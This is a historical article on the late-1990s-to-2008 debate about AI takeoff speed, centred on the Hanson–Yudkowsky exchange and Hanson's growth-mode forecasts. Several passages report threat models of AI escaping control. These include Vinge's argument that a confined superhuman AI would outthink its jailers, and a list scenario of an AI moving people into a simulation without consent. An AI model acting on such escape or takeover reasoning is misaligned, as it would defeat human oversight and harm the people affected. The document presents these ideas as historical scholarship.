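# The debate over AI takeoff speed around 2008

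## What takeoff meant in 2008 and who was discussing it

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. From the late 1990s on, a small group of futurists, economists and AI researchers argued, mostly on mailing lists and blogs, about how long that transition would take, whether one project could go through it alone, and whether people would survive it. The longest exchange came in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions for about a month on a blog they shared. Their posts make up most of the ebook *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

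### Good's argument

The idea behind the debate goes back to the first years of computing. Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early ideas. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a reason. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes only a few sentences:

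1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people managed to design the first one, it could presumably design something better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
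5. People will therefore never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, on one condition: it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Quotations of the passage sometimes stop just before that proviso. James Barrat, writing in Gizmodo, is too generous in calling the argument "a simple and elegant proof". The first three steps more or less follow from the definition, but the fourth depends on how much each machine improves on the last, and Good gives no figure for that. If each new machine brought half the gain of the one before, the improvements would never stop, but their sum would never reach twice the first gain. The argument also sets no timescale, so each generation could take a decade or an hour.

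An earlier version has a premise that bears more directly on speed. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would then produce a baby Newton or better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. If going from an ordinary mind to Newton's is such a small step in engineering terms, a machine that matches ordinary people will soon surpass them.

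Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also guessed that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", an idea that was unfashionable in 2008 but now looks much more accurate than his timing.

### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the idea a date and its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on steady improvement in computer hardware. He also added three possible routes besides a superhuman computer. A network might "wake up" together with its users,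 an interface might become so close that user and machine count as one superhuman mind, or the brain might be improved biologically.

Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the world stop working at that point. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation in the 1950s, apparently about ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

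Vinge drew his argument about speed from evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after the event, or a day or two, he admitted, "I have only analogies to point to".

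Vinge was also more pessimistic than Good about control. He wrote that Good's machine would be nobody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought locking it up would fail, because if it thought a million times faster than its jailers, it would have some 2,700 years to think while they did one day's thinking. A ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first, he argued, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage.

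A later version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* by Vinge (1993) with notes he added in 2003, includes what he considered the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that people might get the hardware but never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Every doubling of computing power would then add the same amount, so each further gain would take twice as much hardware as the last. Good's fourth step leaves out this question about returns.

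### Three meanings of "singularity"

People soon used Vinge's word "singularity" to mean different things. Yudkowsky distinguished three of these meanings in a September 2007 post on MIRI's blog, and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

- **Accelerating change.** Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong form, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can date future inventions with fair precision. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
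- **Event horizon.** Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. In the strong form, nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because to know what a superhuman mind would do you would have to be at least as smart. Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong form, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces minds far beyond the human before it meets physical limits. The advocates are Good and Yudkowsky himself.

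Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, denies both that the future is unpredictable and that progress would speed up once the engineers think at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky was a little unfair to Vinge, whose essay does offer guesses about the world after the singularity.

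The chain-reaction analogy repairs Good's fourth step by adding the condition that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Call that average *k*. If *k* is below one, a single improvement eventually leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, including itself, which is ten when *k* is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. If *k* is above one, the series grows until something outside it stops it. But MIRI's post gives no measurement of *k*, and much of the later argument was in effect about whether anyone could know it in advance.

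Hanson used "singularity" in yet another sense in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post. He meant any sudden jump to a faster rate of growth, and he counted about four in history: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky objected that to use one word for both self-improving AI and farming "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". This was a reasonable objection, though Yudkowsky's own preferred term also favours his side.

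### Hard, soft and local takeoff

A hard takeoff takes hours to weeks and gives little warning, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades. A takeoff of several months falls between the two. In his 2003 notes, Vinge put a hard takeoff at a few hundred hours, or about two weeks, and a soft takeoff at decades, perhaps more than a century. List discussions from 1998 to 2005 made both terms familiar.

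A takeoff is local when one project outgrows the rest of the world, and global when the whole economy speeds up together. This distinction is separate from speed. Hanson, for example, expected a takeoff that was both global and extremely fast. He thought the next jump in growth would take a few years at most and leave the world economy with a doubling time of between a week and a month, but he expected it to produce only moderate inequality.

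"Foom" was the informal word for a takeoff that was hard and local, meaning inside a single AI system or project. The usual mechanism was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson later summarized Yudkowsky's claim as saying that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could, within, say, a weekend, become able to take over the world. People used the word more loosely at the time. Hanson used the title "Emulations Go Foom" for his own scenario, which starts from computer models of scanned human brains.

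The term "Friendly" also caused confusion. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. Hanson at first wrote as if an unfriendly AI were one that came to dominate its competitors. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a single all-powerful mind could be perfectly Friendly, and said the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Hanson then reworded the post.

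### The people and the places

The oldest meeting place was the Extropians list, a mailing list from the early 1990s for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Around 2000 Yudkowsky started a narrower list, SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person can discuss calmly. In the same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summits, annual public conferences in California, the third of which was in October 2008. The institute was still tiny. A commenter under Hanson's June post, apparently referring to it, said it had one research fellow and was looking for one more.

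The academic base for the discussion was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005. It sponsored Overcoming Bias, a blog on human error and how to avoid it, where Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers from late 2006. The blog's readers included sceptics about the singularity, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who mentions in *The Singularity Is Far* that he had been reading it for two years.

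Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate of the Oxford institute. He had also been an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason, a magazine he wrote for. Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's research fellow, had no university training and had been writing about superhuman AI since his teens. Outsiders often found him hard to take. The journalist John Horgan recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that their recorded 2008 conversation "didn't go well".

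Carl Shulman, a young researcher close to the Singularity Institute, wrote two guest posts on brain emulation. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote one on what emulations would be worth to investors.

### What AI could do in 2008

None of them could point to a machine much like the ones they were arguing about. A chess computer had beaten the world champion in 1997, and in 2007 driverless cars had navigated a mock town in a contest run by the US military. At the board game Go, a program beat a professional in August 2008 with a head start of nine stones. Translation software could give the gist of a web page. No program could hold a real conversation. That October the chatbot Elbot fell short of fooling 30 percent of the judges in a Turing test. An early reply to *New AI "Elbot" Scores 20% On Turing Test!* (2008), a post on the site MetaFilter, was "ELIZA ALERT!", a reference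 to a chatbot of the 1960s. Each of these programs did only what its makers had built it to do. The best-known attempt at a program that improved its own methods, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, dated from around 1980 and had stalled. Hanson took this record at face value and accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades away. Yudkowsky thought one could learn little from the record about a new kind of machine. So both men drew most of their evidence from elsewhere, Hanson from the history of economic growth and Yudkowsky from evolution and the human brain.

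### The exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been touching on the subject for months. On 31 May 2008 Yudkowsky published *A Premature Word on AI*, partly in reply to Hanson. In June the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum published an issue on the singularity, which included Hanson's article *Economics Of The Singularity*. Hanson read the whole issue and was sad that only Vinge had responded directly to anybody else. He thought of engaging opponents himself but feared he was "too low status to be worth the bother".

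Hanson set out his case from past growth on 20 June. His co-blogger Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with the post "Optimization and the Singularity", which he called a down payment on his own view. They talked again at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted known growth curves, something Yudkowsky had never thought it needed to do.

The main series of posts began on 12 November with Hanson's "Fund UberTool?", about an imaginary company whose tools improve one another until it can take over most industries. In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on making it friendly. Their largest disagreement, he wrote, was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would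 go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

*Emulations Go Foom* followed on 22 November, the guest posts came next, and the exchange continued into mid-December. The pair debated once more, this time live, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

The 2013 ebook is the easiest way to read all this, but it does not always keep the original titles, order and dates. It prints Yudkowsky's June post among those of November and changes "Singularity" to "Intelligence Explosion" in its title (the LessWrong wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the original titles). It also dates Hanson's "AI Go Foom" to 10 November 2008. That must be a mistake, since the post opens by quoting "Setting the Stage", which Hanson did not publish until the 18th.

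## How the words hard and soft takeoff came into use, 1998 to 2005

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about takeoff speed in September 1998, ten years before their exchange on Overcoming Bias. They were discussing Vinge's essay on the Extropians list, and they made rough versions of much of what they would say in 2008. Vinge used the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" together in his contribution to the discussion but did not define them. He and Yudkowsky later defined them in different ways.

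The idea of a takeoff lasting hours or weeks is a little older than the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". Clemmensen (1996) described one in *Paths to the Singularity*, though he did not call it a takeoff. He expected the first superhuman entity to be a partnership between software on the internet and one or more people. It would first rewrite its own software to make the best possible use of every computer it could reach, which would take "a few hours at most". Next it would buy control of suitable companies and order new machine tools. Clemmensen thought a planner of human intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this second step, and that the entity might need only hours. He thought anything later was impossible to predict.

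### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, thought people usually talked past one another because each had a different singularity in mind. He therefore wanted the list to criticise one person's claims, and chose Vinge's. The discussion ran from 6 to 19 September. The participants included Bostrom, the Extropian leader Max More, the programmer Hal Finney, the writer Damien Broderick and Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen during the discussion.

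Vinge had linked the speed of progress to the speed of the hardware that does the thinking. Hanson saw no such link in the historical record. Growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, though brains ran no faster, and had hardly changed over the past century, even as computers became vastly faster. Finney answered that computers might still make up too small a share of the world's thinking power to have a visible effect on growth.

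Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, claimed that a seed AI, his term for an early AI built to understand and rewrite its own design, would develop in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Each gain in intelligence lets the AI make its own code more efficient. If that frees enough capacity to produce another gain, improvement continues by itself. If not, it stops until the programmers change something or add hardware. Yudkowsky thought a slow, steady climb was unlikely because each gain would have to be only just enough to produce the next. In the chain-reaction analogy, *k* is above one during a snap and below one at a bottleneck.

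As stated, this claim describes the shape of the curve, not its speed. Yudkowsky conceded that a seed AI might run slowly enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion".

Hanson asked what the theory was based on, if not comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. He thought those cases were evidence against it. Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they have already used up the easy ones. Growth is social, so a whole economy improves together rather than one creature improving alone. Big, easy gains are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of big, easy gains when nothing else had.

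Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." He thought the comparisons did not apply because evolution had improved humans from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. Two days later, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote this as an equation, *y′* = P(*y*), where *y* is the AI's ability, *y′* is how fast that ability grows, and P(*y*) is the rate of progress an AI of that ability can achieve. Human intelligence had grown at a rate set by evolution, which did not speed up as people became cleverer. He added that he would bet everything he owned that a real seed AI would not follow the equation, which he meant only to show why analogies with history fail.

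The equation separates a feedback loop from growth driven from outside, but a feedback loop alone is not enough for a sudden takeoff. If P(*y*) is the square root of *y*, an AI four times as able improves only twice as fast. Its ability then grows roughly with the square of time, without stopping or exploding. If P(*y*) equals *y*, ability doubles at a constant interval. The doublings come closer together only if P(*y*) grows faster than *y*, for example as *y* squared. Yudkowsky offers a choice between easy progress and very hard progress, which leaves out the square-root case, where each gain helps with the next but the next is also harder to find. Hanson made this point when he argued that easy gains come first, and Yudkowsky never really answered it.

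They also disagreed about where progress in AI comes from. Hanson wrote that if it came from half a dozen great insights, they would all fit on a page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky responded by summarizing five systems or methods, including neural networks and Lenat's Eurisko, in a sentence or two each. He compared them to general relativity, whose central insight fits into two sentences that take years to understand. The comparison supports Hanson's view more than Yudkowsky's, because if two sentences take years to understand, most of the knowledge must lie outside them.

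Hanson pointed out that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big insights, and had turned to Cyc, a huge hand-built store of small facts. Yudkowsky said Lenat was wrong, since Cyc had missed all its major goals. Both men discussed Eurisko and Cyc again in 2008.

Yudkowsky argued that long quiet periods in human history end in sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and that Hanson saw only gradual change because he looked at the periods in between. Hanson answered that such leaps had changed the rate of growth, not the level, and that the number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. History might therefore be a reason to expect faster growth, but it gave little reason to expect "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky replied that greater intelligence had sped up culture and population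 but had not fed back into intelligence. This is a fair answer about brains, but it works less well for culture, which Hanson had offered as an example of something that changes itself, since each generation can decide what to teach the next.

Yudkowsky expected the formation of symbols to be the main gap in the design and the AI's overall architecture to be the main bottleneck. Once past that bottleneck, the AI would reach human intelligence. He then predicted a sudden burst of optimisation that would take it far above the human level, though he labelled this step guesswork. On 18 September he told the list that, given a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman AI running within five years. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. That range covers both a hard takeoff and a much slower one.

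### Vinge's three outcomes

Vinge sent his reply to Hanson, who forwarded it to the list on 16 September. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge 1998), he first reduced his position to two points, neither of which concerned speed. He wrote that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. For planning purposes, he then distinguished three outcomes: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff.

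The word "takeoff" was already in use on the list. A few days earlier, in another post under the heading *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) had written that raising human intelligence by technology would have "a relatively long takeoff time". Each round needs two steps, because better technology has to improve people before they can improve the technology, while an AI needs only one step. He also thought the surgery would work properly only if it began in infancy.

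Vinge saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff from AI. He agreed that amplifying human intelligence might be slow to develop, but thought it could turn explosive once it happened, and that it might come out of research that did not seem relevant to the public. The gentlest route came from Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, in which people and their machines gradually become a single global organism. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference thought this had already happened centuries ago. He did not rule out uploading human minds to computers, but in its most conservative form this would give only "weak superhumanity", the same minds running faster.

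If he were betting, which he called "really foolish", he would rank the possibilities like this, from most to least likely:

1. a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution";
2. no singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
3. the amplification of human intelligence, tied with
4. the *Metaman* route.

A fifth line contained only dots. Vinge used "fine-grained distribution" to mean, roughly, systems made of very many small connected processors. The scenario he ranked most likely was therefore a hard takeoff, but not obviously one inside a single project, and none of the four items was a self-contained AI in a laboratory. The second item was the software problem that he later turned into his half-joking law about hardware. He gave no argument for the order. He also gave no probabilities, so the first item could be the most likely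 of the five and still be improbable.

Hanson was disappointed. In his reply the same day, he rightly complained that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than big changes after superhuman minds arrived, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about speed.

The terms still caught on. *Re: singularity logic loop* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes a list member who recalled a group at the Extropian conference Extro-5 comparing models of the singularity, "soft takeoff, hard takeoff, etc." In the hardest version he knew of, the AI would write all the necessary software in the last few minutes and then move everyone into a simulation so smoothly that nobody noticed. He asked "hard takeoff fans" whether he had it right. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could do this, but that moving people without their consent would violate Friendliness.

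### Two definitions

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) still described takeoffs by how long they last: a slow takeoff takes "months or years" to reach a mind beyond human level, and a hard takeoff takes "weeks or hours" to reach superintelligence. He presented both as cautious assumptions, but for different purposes. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic. By the same logic, a forecaster should assume a slow takeoff, and a designer of safe AI should assume a hard one. Yudkowsky also thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

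Two months later, on SL4, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a different definition in *Milestones for GISAI*. He wrote that in a hard takeoff the AI has begun to climb a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and "does not halt until human intelligence has been transcended by a significant margin". The definition does not specify how long this takes. He also warned against using the term for whatever happens as soon as an AI starts to modify its own code, since early changes might lead nowhere.

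The setting explains the choice. Yudkowsky was listing milestones for a program that he had yet to build, beginning with such things as a working concept of "three billiard balls". He guessed that somewhere along the list one could teach it tic-tac-toe. He divided the work into three stages:

- The AI moves towards general intelligence while modifying itself unintelligently.
- It uses its general intelligence to understand and rewrite its own design.
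- It brings its skills up to human level or acquires more hardware, until it reaches the singularity.

Yudkowsky guessed that a hard takeoff would begin after the AI thought in a humanlike way but well before it equalled a human. For safety, however, programmers should assume that it could begin in either of the earlier stages. He thought he knew how to build enough to start a hard takeoff, but not how much of that was necessary, so he could not name a point before which the programmers were safe. They had to finish the work on Friendliness, or at least its essential safeguards, before the takeoff began. That deadline depends on when the AI stops needing its programmers, however long its later improvement takes.

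In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined the terms by time. He said that a soft takeoff takes years, and that people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes "without obvious precursors". Two years earlier, he had said a few hundred hours. He cited Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Charles Stross as authors who describe a soft takeoff, and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" as an example of a hard one. He wanted people to try for a soft takeoff because he thought a hard one would resemble a natural disaster.

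An AI that improves itself unaided over a weekend is in a hard takeoff by both definitions. But one that improves itself for ten years without significant help is in a hard takeoff by Yudkowsky's definition of August 2001 and a soft one by Vinge's. If Clemmensen's partnership of people and software took off in four days and nobody saw it coming, Vinge would call the takeoff hard, but Yudkowsky would not, as long as the people were still contributing something important.

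Vinge's definition, based on duration, does not cover whether anyone can still steer the takeoff. It also leaves unclear what to call a takeoff that is over in a week but that everybody had expected for years. Yudkowsky's definition, based on autonomy, does not cover how long the rest of the world has to react. He also did not say whether "significant" human input includes building chips for an AI that writes all its own code. Hanson later described their disagreement as being about an AI that becomes overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning, which is closer to Vinge's definition. The 2008 form of Yudkowsky's self-improvement argument is closer to his own definition.

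### Yudkowsky's forecast of a date

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and called 2005 preferable, though as a goal rather than a prediction. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Fehlinger (2001) quoted with delight a list of Yudkowsky's changed opinions, according to which his predicted date had moved from 2025 to 2008 by January 2001.

In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) said he had changed his estimate mainly because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. He reasoned that the brain needs so many neurons largely because each fires only about two hundred times a second, and that fast chips could do the same work with far less computing power. He added that nanotechnology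 and, to a lesser extent, other fields had moved faster than he expected. By then he thought 2025 was "ridiculously far" past the likely date.

Another list member asked where the design, the funding and the staffing plan were. Yudkowsky answered that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. Atkins (2001) quoted this answer in her next message, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*

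In the best-known version of the forecast, Yudkowsky wrote on behalf of his team that their AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes this version and dates it to 2001. Yudkowsky's own messages from the period gave similar dates. *Re: Posthuman Politics* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a probability curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell "to below 5% at 2005 and 2020", provided there was no nuclear war or similar disaster and the Singularity Institute existed. He was at least 90 percent sure of those fifteen years if he meant the chance of an earlier or a later date, but less sure if he meant the chance for each single year. In January 2002, *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002) repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 and gave 2008 to 2015 as the more likely part of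 it. He later explained that the narrower range had been his real guess, and that he had moved its ends outward until anything beyond them seemed unlikely.

He was not unusual among his friends. Clemmensen expected the singularity in 2006. Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, put the earliest predictions of a hard takeoff at 2005 to 2010 and said that by 2040 at the latest people should be able to bring one about by brute force, trying all possible programs. Others on the Extropians list expected to wait about fifty years.

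The forecast was wrong. Garfinkel calls it a clear miss and evidence that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, though he admits that he picked his examples to make that case. Yudkowsky has disowned his early writings, and he originally described the forecast as a guess that depended heavily on funding. He based both the date and his picture of a hard takeoff inside one small project on the belief that a few people with the right design and a modest cluster of computers could do the job. The missed date is some evidence against that belief and that picture, though it does not by itself show that a takeoff, once begun, would be slow.

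## Hanson's forecast from past growth rates

Hanson at first argued that explosive growth was hard to achieve. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow very fast. Investors race one another and start each project as soon as it promises a normal return, so a technology that greatly improves only some projects adds little to growth. It has to raise the return on the worst project that investors still fund, which means improving nearly every kind of capital at once. Otherwise whatever improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, for example, but training people who understood both computers and a particular business was not. Hanson thought it unlikely that any single technology could overcome this, but that all new technologies together might do so in about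 a century and a half.

In the same month, Hanson drew a different answer from the historical record. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he told the Extropians list that within about fifty years the economy might switch to a doubling time of between one month and four years. In March 2000 he posted a revision, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), in which he wrote that he basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century.

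### Two million years of data

Hanson set out the full model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) and revised it in 2000. He divided the past into a few long eras, or growth modes. In each, world product, the market value of everything people produce in a year, doubled at a roughly steady interval. Historians had often described the past this way, but Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted the description to data.

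No one recorded world product before modern times. Hanson took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had derived them from population estimates. In poor societies, income per head and population growth tend to move together, and DeLong (1998) used that relationship to estimate income before 1820. For the oldest dates, Hanson substituted newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 points.

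Hanson first fitted a sum of exponentials. Each term grows at its own constant rate, so a fast-growing term that starts tiny eventually overtakes the others. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola, a curve on which growth speeds up continuously, had an error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004. The comparison slightly favors the exponentials because the four-term sum has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three.

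One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era and seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried a second formula, which combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). If *a* is 1, this is a plain sum. A large *a* makes the switch between modes sudden, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. The best value of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson interpreted this to mean that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other grow.

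This second version needed only three terms and had an average error of 1.7 percent. Hanson preferred it, although the two versions give very different results for industry and for whatever comes next:

| Era | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Doubling time, preferred fit | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 900 years |
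| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode | 3 weeks to 4 years | 9 to 16 days | "a week to a month" |

The economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. In the preferred fit, the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century was a stage in a slow transition to that rate. The growth rate at any moment is a weighted average of the old rate and the new one, and the weight gradually shifts towards the new. Hanson estimated that the halfway point would come in 2020. Growth in that year should then be midway between the almost zero growth of the farming era and 11 percent a year, which doubles output in 6.3 years. That comes to about 5.5 percent, or a doubling every twelve or thirteen years.

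### Working the extrapolation

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as earlier ones. In his June 2008 article he put the jump to farming at 250-fold and the jump to industry at 60-fold. Applied to a doubling time of 15 years, they give:

- 15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months
- 15 years ÷ 250 = 22 days, or about three weeks

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that the economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month", whereas the paper forecast 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He did not explain the difference. He most likely started from the 6.3-year doubling time of his preferred fit, since dividing it by 60 gives about five and a half weeks and dividing it by 250 gives about nine days. He may instead have rounded the paper's forecast.

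His date for the jump suggests the same origin. Hanson wrote that the industrial economy had doubled ten times and that animal brains had doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared. He expected the next jump around 2075 if industry also lasted for sixteen doublings. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098, whereas the paper's preferred fit, in which growth keeps speeding up, gives 2072.

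But elsewhere in the article, Hanson wrote that growth had been relatively steady since 1950 and that the doubling time was approaching 15 years. If so, his forecast should have been three weeks to three months. If the doubling time was instead approaching 6.3 years, growth should have risen to about 5.5 percent a year by 2020, but since 2000 it has mostly been between 3 and 4 percent.

The choice of formula makes an even larger difference. In the sum of four terms, the past speedups range from about 4-fold to about 270-fold, so the next doubling time could be anything from three weeks to four years. The slow end of that range depends on the unnamed 58-year term, which Hanson had a reason to distrust. But he also tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century, when world product actually grew 37-fold. The sum of four terms forecast 35-fold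 growth, while the fit he preferred forecast only 22-fold because it put the change to industry at about 2060. This result counts against his preferred fit, and Hanson concluded from the test that the method was better at forecasting growth rates than dates.

The predicted dates are weak. In the preferred fit, if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson thought this meant a transition might be overdue, but it could equally be called a failed forecast. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

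In the paper, Hanson also illustrated the jump with a new growth mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks and the first noticeable effect comes in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. In the 2008 article, about three years after the first unusual growth, the economy doubles within a year, and it might grow a million-fold in the next two years.

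Hanson was less sure of this forecast than the magazine version suggests. The article opens with him saying "I expect" a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog he called this a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, where he wrote only that a break "may" follow and described it as "just as dramatic". In the abstract of a later version of the growth paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

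### Why machine labour could cause the jump

The pattern of past jumps does not identify the cause of the next one, so Hanson looked for it with the same reasoning about bottlenecks that had made him doubtful in 1998. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small share of the economy. Even a radical form of nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of US output. Human labour is the exception, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages and nearly every activity needs labour.

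But machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing an explosion. To explain why that could change, Hanson described the economy's tasks as a landscape, with higher ground for tasks where people have a greater advantage over machines. An ocean covers the tasks that machines do best, and it rises as machines become cheaper or more capable.

Automation has two effects on workers. When machines become able to do a task, they substitute for the people who do it, so those workers lose out. But different tasks are mostly complements, so doing one of them better makes the others more valuable. When machines began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers and stable hands earned less, while machinists and car designers earned more. So far the second effect has been larger, and people have moved to tasks that machines can't yet do.

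Hanson's argument depends on the landscape having a wide plateau. If machines are almost good enough at a huge number of jobs, a small further improvement floods all of them at once. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were emulations of human brains, because their strengths and weaknesses would resemble those of people. Growth would then speed up for three reasons:

- Factories can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one. Hanson thought this alone could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
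- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. When most workers are computers, the cost of a worker falls at that faster rate.
- A faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on developing them, so computers improve faster too.

A standard textbook formula shows why replacing labour matters so much. If output depends on capital to the power of one third and labour to the power of two thirds, doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by only 26 percent, and each further doubling of capital takes more investment. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, investment can double both capital and labour, which doubles output. Growth is then no longer limited by how fast people can be born and trained.

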